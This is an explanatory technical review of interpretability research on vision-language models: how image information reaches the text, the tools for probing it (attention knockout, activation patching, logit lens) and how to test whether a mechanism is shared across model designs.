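# Candidate universal mechanisms in vision-language models and how to test them across designs

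## How a vision-language model is built and how its inner workings are tested

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a street and the question of what colour the bus is, it answers one word piece at a time. Most open models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of feature vectors, lists of numbers that each describe a patch of the picture or a group of patches. A connector maps these vectors into the vector space used by the language backbone. The backbone, which developers first trained on text alone, then produces the answer. Researchers who study the inner workings of these models want to know how the colour of the bus gets from the pixels to the word "blue", and whether the route they find in one model exists in others.

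### From pixels to an answer

Much of this research began with LLaVA-1.5. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from the image half of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions, and Vicuna, a chat model based on Meta's Llama.

The encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Its layers let every patch exchange information with every other, so the output vector for a patch of sky may already contain information about the bus below it. Deleting the tokens at the bus's location may therefore leave some information about the bus in other tokens. The connector, a small network of two fully connected layers, then converts each of the 576 vectors separately. Each vector has 1,024 numbers going in and, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), 5,120 coming out, the width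 of the backbone in the 13-billion-parameter version.

The 576 converted vectors are the image tokens. They take their places in the input sequence in front of the question, whose word pieces occupy the text positions, and from here on the backbone treats both alike. It has 32 layers in the 7B version and 40 in the 13B. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write what layer $\ell$ does to the vector $h_i$ at position $i$, its hidden state, as

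$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention block and $f$ the output of the feed-forward block. The attention block collects information from other positions. The feed-forward block transforms each position by itself. Attention is therefore the only place in the backbone where anything passes from one position to another, and most of the methods below exploit that.

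A mask stops every position from attending to later ones. The image comes before the question, so text positions can draw on the image tokens, whose content stays the same whichever question follows. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry, turns the resulting scores into probabilities and picks the next word piece. It appends that piece to the sequence and repeats the computation until the answer ends.

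Liu and colleagues first trained only the connector, on 558,000 image-text pairs, and then trained the connector and the backbone together on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. They kept the encoder frozen throughout. Training the 13B version took about a day on eight A100 chips, which is very little computation by current standards.

### The parts that vary

Almost every part of this recipe has alternatives. The range of these alternatives is visible in two later model families, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025) and Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL3.5 (Wang, Gao and colleagues, *InternVL3.5*, 2025).

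| Part | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | CLIP | SigLIP-2, trained further on varying image sizes | InternViT |
| Connector | Two-layer network, one vector to one token | Two-layer network, a 2×2 block of vectors to one token | Compression to a quarter of the vectors, then a small network |
| Language backbone | Vicuna | Qwen3 | Qwen3 or GPT-OSS |
| Image tokens | Always 576 | Varies with the image | 256 per tile of the image, as few as 64 in the Flash version |
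| Training data for the combined model | About 1.2 million samples | About 2.2 trillion tokens before post-training | About 250 billion tokens before post-training |
| Source | Liu and colleagues | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* | Wang and colleagues |

*How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (2024) explains that InternVL 1.5, an older member of the InternVL family, can cut a large picture into as many as 40 tiles of 256 tokens each, or more than 10,000 image tokens in total. If a model can spare nine tenths of its image tokens, that leaves about 1,000 in this case, but only about 58 in a model that starts with 576.

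Vision encoders differ in how they are trained before being attached to a language model. CLIP and SigLIP-2 learned from images paired with text, while DINOv3 learned from images without captions. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compares DINOv3 with a language-aligned encoder of the same size and finds that the combined model learned more slowly with DINOv3. It attributes this to the distance between DINOv3's features and language.

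Vision-language models differ most fundamentally in their fusion design, the way image features enter the language model. LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 all join the image tokens to the text in one sequence. Qwen3-VL also uses DeepStack, which takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the image positions in the first three layers of the backbone, so the image enters four times in total.

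Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision keeps the image out of the text sequence, and *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with InternVL3 on this point. Added cross-attention layers let the text positions attend to the encoder's features. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the design, describes one such layer after every fourth ordinary attention layer. The backbone has no image positions to update from layer to layer, so each cross-attention layer reads the same unchanged features.

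Chameleon, also from Meta, is a single network trained from the start on images and text as one stream, without a pretrained language backbone. It can produce images as well as words. A learned tokeniser turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 discrete codes, drawn from 8,192 that belong to the same vocabulary as the word pieces. *MoMa* (2024), which builds on this design, puts Chameleon's training at about 10 trillion tokens of mixed images and text.

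### Four tools for looking inside

**Attention maps** are the cheapest thing to inspect. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, and each head computes a table of weights

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ (queries and keys) are two projections of the hidden states, $d_h$ is the width of the head, and $M$ is the mask, which is $-\infty$ wherever a position would attend to a later one and 0 elsewhere. The entry $A_{rc}$ is the share of position $r$'s attention that goes to position $c$, and each row sums to 1. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) uses matrices like $A$ to locate heads whose attention reliably concentrates on image tokens. These heads cluster in certain layers, which vary by model.

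A large attention weight does not establish that the attended position held useful information. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last image token received between 66% and 86% of the attention from text positions to the image, yet its hidden state held almost no information about which animal the image showed. Attention maps are also inconvenient to compare across models because the software does not expose them in one format. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents a remedy for hallucination, reports that capturing the maps in LLaVA models required switching to a plainer implementation of attention, and that the weights for GLM-4V were recomputed separately.

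**Attention knockout** intervenes where a map only observes. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced it for text-only models. To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$ at layer $\ell$, the experimenter overwrites one entry of the mask in every head $j$:

$$M_{rc}^{\ell,j} = -\infty$$

The softmax turns this into a weight of exactly zero and redistributes the attention over the remaining positions. Zhang and colleagues then report the relative change in the probability of the correct answer, $(p_2 - p_1)/p_1$, where $p_1$ is the probability before blocking and $p_2$ the probability after. They block a window of nine neighbouring layers at once because information blocked at one layer may still get through at the next.

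As printed, the rule in their paper blocks image tokens from attending to the question, which the ordinary mask already does. The surrounding text makes clear that they meant to block the question from attending to image tokens, so the indices are reversed. Anyone copying the rule can safely use the version by Geva and colleagues, which puts the attending position first.

If performance collapses, either the answer depended on something crossing at those layers or the redistributed attention disrupted the computation in some other way, which is worth testing with a control. A small drop is harder to interpret. Nothing may have crossed there, the information may have moved on at an earlier layer, or the model may have fallen back on another route. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can use such a fallback.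 Knockout tests whether a connection is necessary, but it doesn't show which connection the undisturbed model uses.

**Activation patching** comes closer to that. It takes two inputs with the same question and different images, say a red square at the top of one picture and at the left of the other. The experimenter runs the model on the second image, stores the hidden states, and copies some of them into a run on the first: all image tokens at layer 12, for example, or all text positions. If the answer switches from "top" to "left", the copied states carried the position of the square, and the later layers relied on them. Salazar and colleagues measure the switch with a restoration score:

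$$\text{restoration score} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{first}}}{p_{\text{second}} - p_{\text{first}}}$$

All three terms are probabilities of the correct answer for the second image, "left" in the example: $p_{\text{first}}$ in an undisturbed run on the first image, $p_{\text{second}}$ in an undisturbed run on the second, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ in the run on the first image with the copied states in place. The score is 0 if the copied states leave this probability unchanged and 1 if they raise it to its value in the undisturbed run on the second image. Scores are clipped to this range and cover only pairs where the model answers correctly for both images in the undisturbed runs.

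The result covers only the chosen image pair, prompt and group of positions, and it does not identify the heads responsible. The score can also mislead. In a variant that copied text states into a run on pure noise, the correct place ranked first among the four permitted answers every time, but the restoration score was only 0.08 because the model ranked words outside the list, such as "center", higher. Reporting accuracy alongside the score guards against this. DeepStack creates another problem, because image tokens copied in the first layer or two of Qwen3-VL still receive the original picture's features at the next entry point unless the experimenter replaces those features as well.

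**The logit lens** asks what the model would answer if it stopped early. It takes the hidden state at the last position after some layer $\ell$ and applies the vocabulary matrix $E$ that normally comes only after the final layer:

$$P_N^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,h_N^{\ell})$$

Plotting the probability of the correct word at each layer shows when the answer becomes readable in the model's output vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues track "blue" and "Blue" separately because, in LLaVA models, the lower-case form becomes more probable in the middle layers before the capitalised form replaces it.

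The lens may miss information that the hidden states contain. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same hidden states. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probe roughly matched the full model's accuracy from about layer 14 on, while the lens did so only in later layers. The lens misses even more in image tokens as they enter the backbone. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) likens these tokens to soft prompts, vectors that steer a language model without corresponding to any word, so comparing them with the vocabulary yields nothing readable. A probe, however, can pick up information that the model never uses.

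### Four candidate mechanisms, mostly from one family

With these tools researchers have described four patterns that might be common to all vision-language models:

1. Visual information moves from the image tokens into the text positions in the middle layers, and the last position picks it up there.
2. The model can lose many of its image tokens at little cost in accuracy.
3. A few image tokens absorb much of the attention, whatever the question is.
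4. Language priors, the answers a model tends to give from text statistics alone, lead it to report objects that are not in the image, an error known as object hallucination.

Much of the evidence comes from LLaVA and related models, probably partly because of the available software. When Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, released a toolkit that extracts hidden states from 16 base models, they knew of no earlier interpretability toolkit for vision-language models that supported more than one. Testing several models also helps little when they are closely related. Zhang and colleagues examined four models from the LLaVA series, all with the same CLIP encoder and similar training data, so a pattern found in all four may come from that encoder and training data rather than hold for vision-language models in general.

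There is reason to doubt that these mechanisms are universal, because backbones already differ on plain text. Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and GPT-J, the facts that build up at a subject's name come mainly from early feed-forward blocks. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention blocks contribute more in Qwen-based models, and Qwen3-VL and most InternVL3.5 models now use Qwen backbones. The fusion design can also change how visual information reaches the text. Serra and colleagues found that it passes mainly through the single end-of-image token in Chameleon, but is spread over many image tokens in a LLaVA model. The first mechanism needs rewording before it can be tested in Llama-3.2-Vision, whose text sequence contains no image tokens for the information to leave.

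Models that share a design can still use it differently. In DeepStack-style models, the image enters the backbone at the ordinary input and at several deeper points. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, recoloured one object in a photograph and fed the altered version to only some of these entry points. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of the answers about that object changed when the deeper entry points received the new colour, and 5% changed when the ordinary input did. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, the new colour changed 65% to 74% of the answers when fed to the ordinary input and none when fed to the deeper entry points. The deeper entry points carry a higher-resolution view in the original model and intermediate encoder features in Qwen3-VL, which may partly explain this reversal. In normal use every entry point receives the same picture,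 so a correct answer doesn't show which one determined it.

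## What would show that two models share a mechanism

The DeepStack results are a reason not to infer a shared mechanism from a shared design. Models built from quite different parts may also respond similarly to interventions. Only an experiment that could come out negative can settle whether two models share a mechanism.

### Same effect, same depth, same component

Suppose a researcher blocks the question from attending to the image tokens in the middle layers of two models, and both lose most of their correct answers. The two models then share the effect of an intervention, which is enough for many purposes. For example, an engineer who wants to drop image tokens halfway through the backbone needs to know that the model stays accurate, but not which attention heads made the tokens dispensable.

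A stronger claim is that the effect occurs at the same depth in both models. Layer 16 is halfway through a 32-layer backbone but only a fifth of the way through an 80-layer one, so the comparison uses normalised depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Even then, a single depth can hide differences in how the effect develops across layers. *Through the LENS* (2026) traces where image and text representations merge inside the backbone. In LLaVA they merge gradually and late, whereas in Qwen3-VL they merge early, partly separate again and recombine late. The representations merge in both models, but "late merging" describes only LLaVA well, and reporting only the layer where they are closest would leave out one of the two merges in Qwen3-VL.

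The strictest claim is that the same kind of component performs the function in both models, such as the same sort of attention head or a single token that collects the image's content, as the end-of-image token does in Chameleon. A researcher has to match components by what they do on a common set of inputs, not by their numbering, because the roles of heads differ from one trained network to the next. Head 5 of layer 14 in one model, for example, has no natural counterpart in another.

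Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, solved a matching problem of this kind for 162 vision models, networks that process images and mostly have no language side at all. They showed every model the same 22,248 pictures of objects and computed how similar each model's internal representations of any two pictures were. They then decomposed each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. A dimension is a list of non-negative numbers, one per picture, so dimensions from networks of different widths are directly comparable. For every two models they paired the dimensions one to one, which stops a single popular dimension from serving as the match for several others, and averaged the agreement:

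$$\text{universality}(m,k)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\neq m}\cos^2\!\left(w_{m,k},\,w_{m',\pi(k)}\right)$$

Here $w_{m,k}$ is dimension $k$ of model $m$, $\pi(k)$ is its partner in model $m'$, and $M$ is the number of models. Any two lists of non-negative numbers overlap somewhat, so Mahner and colleagues shuffled the pictures to estimate chance overlap and calibrated the scores so that chance lies near 0.

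The highest score was 0.54. Independent runs on the same model reached a median of 0.84, so the best dimensions reached 64% of the attainable agreement. Comparisons of components across vision-language models need two reference points, the agreement expected by chance and the agreement between runs on the same model. These scores are correlational, so a dimension may recur in many networks without any of them relying on it.

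### From a claim to a test

Showing that two models share a mechanism starts with stating the claim in a form that a measurement can contradict. "Visual information moves into the text positions in the middle layers" is hard to contradict because it doesn't specify how much information moves or where the middle begins. A testable version, invented here as an example, is that blocking attention from the question to the image tokens between normalised depths 0.3 and 0.6 lowers the probability of the correct answer by at least 20%, and by more than blocking the same attention in an equal number of layers elsewhere.

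The researcher then fixes the measure before looking at any new model. Much of this work is adapting the measure to a different design. Zhang and colleagues blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in LLaVA models, which is 28% of a 32-layer backbone but 23% of a 40-layer one, so a researcher applying the method to a deeper model has to decide whether to keep the nine layers or the percentage. It helps to check how much such choices matter. When Salazar and colleagues repeated their activation patching on Qwen3-VL-4B with three neighbouring layers at once instead of one, the model's preferred pathways stayed the same. Making the choice after seeing the results raises the risk of false positives. Even if no layer has a real effect, testing each of 32 layers at the usual 5% level will produce an average of 1.6 significant results.

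The choice of models depends on the aim. To show that a mechanism is general, researchers should test models that differ in as many ways as possible. If the effect appears with several encoders, backbones and fusion designs, it does not require any particular one of them. To explain why some models lack the mechanism, researchers should compare models that differ in only one part, because any other difference could also be the cause. These controlled variants usually have to be trained for the purpose.

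The next step is an intervention, because attention patterns alone do not suffice for a causal explanation, as *From Vision to Language* (2026) also notes. The intervention needs a control of similar size, since almost any damage to a network lowers its accuracy. Du and colleagues applied the same intervention when asking about an object they had edited and one they had left alone, which let them separate a response to the edit from a general disturbance. They also point to FiVL, which compares masking the region that holds the answer with masking random regions of equal area.

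The model must also perform well enough before an intervention for its accuracy to fall measurably. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) examines how four models read diagrams of nodes and edges. The experimenters replaced hidden states with their average over the dataset wherever a probe could read a property from them. Accuracy fell in all four models for node colour, node shape and edge colour. On some other properties the models were already close to chance, so accuracy could barely fall and the intervention was uninformative. For the number of edges, the probe succeeded at every position in most layers, so the targeted condition and its control were the same, and the experimenters had to devise a more selective intervention.

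Finally, before running anything, the researcher writes down what would count as failure. With the invented threshold of 20%, the claim holds in a model if the whole confidence interval for the drop lies above 20%, and fails if the whole interval lies below. If the interval includes 20%, or if undisturbed accuracy is near chance, the test is inconclusive for that model. The researcher also sets a rule for exceptions. One clear failure refutes a claim about all vision-language models, while a claim about most of them needs a number and a list of the models it covers.

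### A scale of evidence

Evidence for a shared mechanism comes in four grades. A checkpoint, in the table, is one saved version of a trained model.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One model | That the pattern comes from a handful of images or prompts | Whether it exists outside this checkpoint |
| Several released models | That the pattern is peculiar to one checkpoint | Which part causes a difference, and whether a shared part causes the agreement |
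| A matched pair or grid, in which one part changes at a time | That different data or training recipes cause the difference | Whether the model's answers depend on the pattern |
| A grid with a causal intervention | That the pattern is a by-product with no influence on the answer | The influence of everything that all cells of the grid have in common |

A careful causal test on a single model stays in the top row because it shows only what that model relies on. Two separate things improve from the top row to the bottom, the choice of models and what is done to them, and a study can do well on one but badly on the other. Salazar and colleagues ran the same patching experiments on Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They found broadly similar routes, with somewhat lower restoration scores in the last two. This is causal evidence from three models, but the models differ in encoder,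 connector and training data, so the comparison can't show what lowered the scores.

*Through the LENS* has the same problem when it describes the contrast between LLaVA and Qwen3-VL as architecture-dependent. Architecture may be the cause, but the Qwen model also has a newer backbone and far more training, and either could have produced the early merging. Consecutive releases from one developer, such as InternVL3 and InternVL3.5, are closer to a matched pair, though developers seldom change only one thing between releases.

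Comparing a pair of models shows the effect of changing one part while the others stay at one setting. A grid repeats that change at other settings, where the effect can differ enough to reverse a conclusion. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, two encoders and two backbones make four models that share their data and training recipe. The measure is the percentage of correct answers that become wrong when an attention knockout stops question tokens from attending to image tokens in the middle layers.

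| | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone A | 2% | 4% |
| Backbone B | 24% | 26% |

Replacing backbone A with backbone B raises the measure by 22 points, whichever encoder is attached. Replacing encoder 1 with encoder 2 raises it by 2 points, whichever backbone is behind it. The interaction is the amount by which the encoder effect changes with the backbone. With $y$ for the value in a cell,

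$$I=(y_{B2}-y_{B1})-(y_{A2}-y_{A1})=(26-24)-(4-2)=0$$

The backbone accounts for almost all of the variation. Models with backbone B depend heavily on the connection, while models with backbone A barely do, so it would be wrong to claim that vision-language models in general depend on it.

If the last cell were 50% instead of 26%, the interaction would be $(50-24)-(4-2)=24$ points. The backbone effect would be 22 points with encoder 1 and 46 with encoder 2, so the average of 34 would describe neither. The encoder effect would be 2 points with backbone A and 26 with backbone B. The high value would require both backbone B and encoder 2. A researcher who compared the encoders only on backbone A would conclude that the encoder hardly matters.

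Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. In the first version of the grid, encoder 2 adds 2 points in both rows, which doubles the value with backbone A but raises it by a twelfth with backbone B. Comparing ratios would therefore show an interaction, while comparing differences would show none, so the scale is another choice to fix in advance.

### Families of models built for comparison

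Training vision-language models to compare them largely began with two projects in 2024. Both evaluated their models by benchmark scores, so they provide methods and usable models more than findings about mechanisms.

In *Prismatic VLMs*, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) reproduced LLaVA-1.5 and then changed one feature at a time, such as the encoder, the backbone, the image resizing method or the training data. They kept the random initialisation and the order of the training batches fixed. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks covering question answering, localisation (drawing a box around a described object) and harder sets such as POPE, whose yes-or-no questions test for object hallucination. They released every checkpoint, so anyone can run knockouts or patching on these variants without training them. Training another variant is also practical, since one of their 7B models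 took less than nine hours on eight A100 chips.

In one of their matched pairs, a model built on Llama-2 and another built on Vicuna, which is Llama-2 after chat training, did not differ significantly in overall score (p = 0.35). But in the answers the experimenters read, the Vicuna version was wordier and hallucinated more. If two models can reach the same scores with such different answers, equal scores are not evidence that they share a mechanism.

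Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Cambrian-1*, attached 23 encoders to Vicuna-1.5-7B with matched hyperparameters, including CLIP, DINOv2, a segmentation model and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Models with language-trained encoders generally scored higher, especially on charts and text within images. Input resolution also varied between encoders, from 224 to 1,024 pixels, so the comparison was not strictly controlled. Tong and colleagues also tested their models without images. On four benchmarks, including the college-level test MMMU and the diagram test AI2D, the average score changed by less than 5%, so two models could process images in entirely different ways and still score the same on such a test.

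The two projects got conflicting results on two points about training. Karamcheti and colleagues found that a separate first stage for the connector was unnecessary and that training the encoder along with the rest made the models worse. Tong and colleagues found that the first stage helped, and helped more as data increased, and that training the encoder improved results on nearly all benchmarks. Each project's comparisons were matched, but the two projects used different data and different tests. Karamcheti and colleagues saw the most damage on localisation tasks such as RefCOCO, which Tong and colleagues did not use. A matched comparison shows the effect of a change under one recipe, and that effect may reverse under another.

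In both projects most of the encoders were transformers, which are built on attention, so a pattern in the image tokens could stem from the encoder's own attention. In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026) placed four more varied families of encoders in front of Vicuna-7B: a standard vision transformer (ViT); MaxViT, which mixes convolution with attention; MambaVision, which mixes state-space layers with attention; and VMamba, a pure state-space model. VMamba has no attention. It scans the grid of patches in four directions and updates a running summary as it goes. All encoders in the main comparison had learned to classify the same ImageNet pictures at the same resolution, were then frozen, and produced 196 image tokens each. The instruction data, training settings and random seed were also the same.

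On localisation, the smallest VMamba scored 39.2 and the smaller of the two standard transformers scored 17.8. On question answering, the scores were 62.1 and 57.3. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla suggest that scanning the grid preserves information about where things are. Their evidence consists of scores and a few similarity maps, so the mechanism behind the gain remains a conjecture.

Even this design could not hold everything equal, because matching the number of tokens meant taking features from a different point inside the encoder. ViT keeps one resolution throughout, while the other three families shrink the grid in four stages, and only the third stage yields 196 tokens. Taking features from that stage suited MaxViT but hurt MambaVision. The choice of stage decided whether the smallest MambaVision scored above the small transformer on question answering. It scored 58.7 with 49 tokens from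 the fourth stage, slightly above the transformer, and 54.4 with 196 tokens from the third stage, clearly below it.

The study also contains a real example of an interaction. Some encoders with further training in object detection produced models that could barely localise anything. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla replaced the two-layer connector with a three-layer one. The localisation score rose by 31.5 points for ViTDet-L, a transformer, from 13.1 to 44.6, but by only 1.2 for VMamba-B, from 15.0 to 16.2. Testing ViTDet-L alone would have suggested that the connector caused the failure, while testing VMamba-B alone would have suggested that it didn't. Changing VMamba-B's input from 1,333 by 800 pixels to a square 512 by 512 raised its score to 45.6. ViTDet-L had received square images throughout, so the two cases differed in both encoder and image shape, and the difference in the connector's effect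 can only be attributed to the two together.

### LatentLens, a completed test on a grid

In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of design to test whether image tokens inside the backbone carry meanings that can be put into words. They paired each of three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) with each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B). In each of the nine combinations, they trained only the connector, on the same set of detailed captions, and froze the rest. DINOv2 was trained without text, so the comparison could show whether readable image tokens require an encoder trained with text.

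LatentLens compares the hidden state of an image token with hidden states that the same language model produces while processing about three million short descriptions of pictures. It then describes the token using the words that belong to the five most similar states. For a patch of a church tower, for example, the closest match might be "clocks" from a phrase about a stone tower. GPT-5 received the five words and the image, with the area around the patch marked. It counted the token as interpretable if at least one word named something visible there, something conceptually related, or something elsewhere in the picture. This criterion is lenient, but GPT-5 agreed with human judges in 84% of 1,020 cases, and a connector trained for only 100 steps scored about 12%, roughly the level of chance.

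In almost all nine combinations of vision encoder and language model, 60% to 85% of the image tokens were interpretable at almost every layer. DINOv2 did about as well as the encoders trained with text, but its captions were much worse, scoring 4.3 to 4.5 out of ten against 6.6 to 7.1 for the others, so interpretable tokens don't guarantee good answers. The differences between combinations are not negligible, though Krojer and colleagues describe them as minor. Averaged over layers, Llama 3 reached 77% with DINOv2 and 62% with SigLIP, while Qwen2 reached 74% with SigLIP. These figures suggest that both the encoder and the language model make some difference, but working out how they interact would also require the result for Qwen2 with DINOv2. Each figure is based on 100 patches, which gives a standard error of about 4.6 points at a single layer for a score of 70%, so small gaps between combinations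 are not meaningful.

Results for the same nine models were different with EmbeddingLens, an older method that compares image tokens with the fixed vectors of the vocabulary instead of with words in context. It rated 34% to 62% of the tokens as interpretable with OLMo, 20% to 50% with Llama 3 and fewer than 20% with Qwen2. This strong backbone effect largely disappears with LatentLens. A researcher who had used only EmbeddingLens would have reported that image tokens are readable only with certain backbones.

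The training task, which all nine models shared, turned out to matter more than the parts that varied. Krojer and colleagues changed the task for one combination, OLMo with CLIP, from writing captions to answering "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. The share of interpretable tokens fell from 72% to 38%, and the few words that still matched were generic ones such as "upper" and "background". The agreement across the grid therefore holds for models that learned by describing pictures. Comparing the nine models could not have revealed this condition, because they all learned that way.

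Scores for six released models varied much more than those in the grid. Molmo-7B-D scored 86% and Molmo-72B 78%, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 55% to 62%, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B scored only 33% to 35%. Size alone does not seem to explain the low scores, since Molmo-72B is the largest of the six and has the second-highest score. The grid followed Molmo's training recipe and used its caption data, which may partly explain why the Molmo models resemble it most. The six models differ in too many ways for these scores to identify the cause, but they show that a range measured on small controlled variants need not hold for models in use.

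LatentLens also shows that models can share a pattern without sharing the depth at which it occurs. In all fifteen models, image tokens entering the backbone resembled text from later layers more than text from the first ones. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. The leap ends at layer 8 of 32 in OLMo with SigLIP, at layer 16 of 28 in Qwen2 with SigLIP and at layer 4 of 28 in the released Qwen2-VL, which gives normalised depths of 0.25, 0.57 and 0.14. These depths are coarse because the reference states came from only eight layers, with none between 8 and 16.

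On the scale of evidence, this is a matched grid without a causal intervention. Krojer and colleagues say they have not shown whether the readings affect what a model does. They tried deleting either the interpretable or the uninterpretable tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but considered the results too preliminary to publish because some language models behaved very strangely.

### How such tests go wrong

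Some measures change with the number of image tokens even when nothing else does. If a model spreads its attention to the image evenly, each token receives 0.17% of it in LLaVA-1.5, which has 576 image tokens, and 1.6% in a more compressed model with 64. A researcher who calls every token above 1% an attention sink would find none in the first model and 64 in the second. Dividing each token's share by the even share removes this artefact. Comparisons of how many tokens can be removed also need to account for the number of image tokens.

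Training only once per cell is another weakness, and fixing the random seed does not remove it. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable but does not show how much the result would change with another seed. It also does not give all variants the same starting weights, since a connector for a wider encoder has a different shape. Suppose that the score in each cell of a two-by-two grid varies independently across seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With one run per cell, the average encoder effect then has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the interaction one of $2\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 3 points, the encoder effect of 2 in the invented grid is indistinguishable from noise, while an interaction of 24 is four standard deviations from zero.

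Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla trained with one seed, which leaves some doubt about why some of their models collapsed. Among the detection-trained transformers, the smallest and the largest localised well, at 43.7 and 35.4, but the middle one fell to 13.1. An unlucky run could produce this pattern, and the deeper connector that fixed it also started from different random weights. The deeper connector improved all four models they tried it on, so bad luck probably isn't the full explanation, but only repeated runs could show how much of the 31.5-point gain came from the connector. In LatentLens, a second seed changed the overall share of interpretable tokens by just 0.4 points, yet on average only 2.5 of a token's five nearest words stayed the same. Because the details can change while the average stays stable, any claim about individual tokens or heads is harder to support.

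Released models are often relatives, like the many with Qwen3 backbones, and then count for less than their number suggests. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If $n$ observations fall into groups of size $g$, and members of a group correlate at $\rho$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(g-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten models from two families of five, with a correlation of 0.8 inside each family, are worth about 2.4. The correlation is rarely known in practice, but a researcher can leave out one family at a time and see whether the result survives. Mahner and colleagues did so with their 162 vision models, and the ranking of dimensions by universality stayed largely intact, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

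The last problem is that few groups can train a grid of large models, so the variants tend to be small and briefly trained. Karamcheti and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to models of 70 billion parameters or to connectors that compress the image. LatentLens offers a direct comparison on one internal property. In its controlled models, trained on 96,000 examples with a frozen backbone, image tokens changed little through the early and middle layers. Their cosine similarity to their own input state often stayed above 0.8 (1 means the same direction). In the released Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the backbone and used 1.4 trillion tokens, the similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the depth of the network. A mechanism that depends on the layers rewriting image tokens could therefore be absent from the grid but present in the released model. The grid is good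 for finding out which part matters, but researchers then have to repeat the decisive measurement on at least one large model that people actually use.

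## How visual information reaches the text positions in LLaVA-type models

The first hypothesis came from text-only models. Geva and colleagues had found that when such a model completes a sentence about a known subject, facts build up at the subject's name, and attention then carries the relevant one to the last position. In a vision-language model, the image tokens that show a dog might serve the same role as the subject's name. Attention would then carry "dog" straight from them to the last position, which is the direct pathway. But in LLaVA models the question comes between the image and the last position, so the information could also take a text-mediated pathway, moving first to the question's text positions and from there to the last position.

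In June 2024, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues published early evidence that visual information passes through an intermediate location before reaching the text positions. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. According to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, they found that LLaVA retrieves information in layers 1 to 4, while a text-only model does so in layers 4 to 7, and suggested that a few late image tokens hold a summary of the picture. Two studies from October and November 2024 then used attention knockout to look for the route the information takes, and reached different conclusions.

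### Reading an object from its own tokens

The October study, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, first examined where LLaVA-1.5-7B stores information about an object. The experimenters chose photographs from COCO, a collection with labelled objects, that showed simple scenes in which the target object covered about 2% to 4% of the picture. They kept an image only if the model named the object in the original but not when noise covered the object. This excluded objects that the model could guess from their surroundings and left 4,318 images.

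They then replaced chosen image tokens with an average token, computed from 50,000 other images, before the tokens entered the backbone. An average token carries no information about the picture but has a normal size, so it disturbs the network less than a row of zeros would. The model had to describe the image, answer whether the object was there, or answer an open question such as what is on the bed. They wrote 100 items by hand for the open questions. The table gives the share of correct identifications that became wrong.

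| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object's own and their neighbours | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Those with the highest attribution scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Those with unusually large vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Attribution scores use gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the answer "Yes". Replacing the object's tokens and their neighbours reduced performance more than replacing a larger number of high-scoring tokens, so most of the information about an object is near its position in the image. The neighbours matter a great deal, as expected when patches exchange information in the encoder. The paper's abstract reports a drop of over 70%, which holds for descriptions and open questions, but the drop for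 yes-or-no questions was 51%. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, lost 83% to 96% on the three tests.

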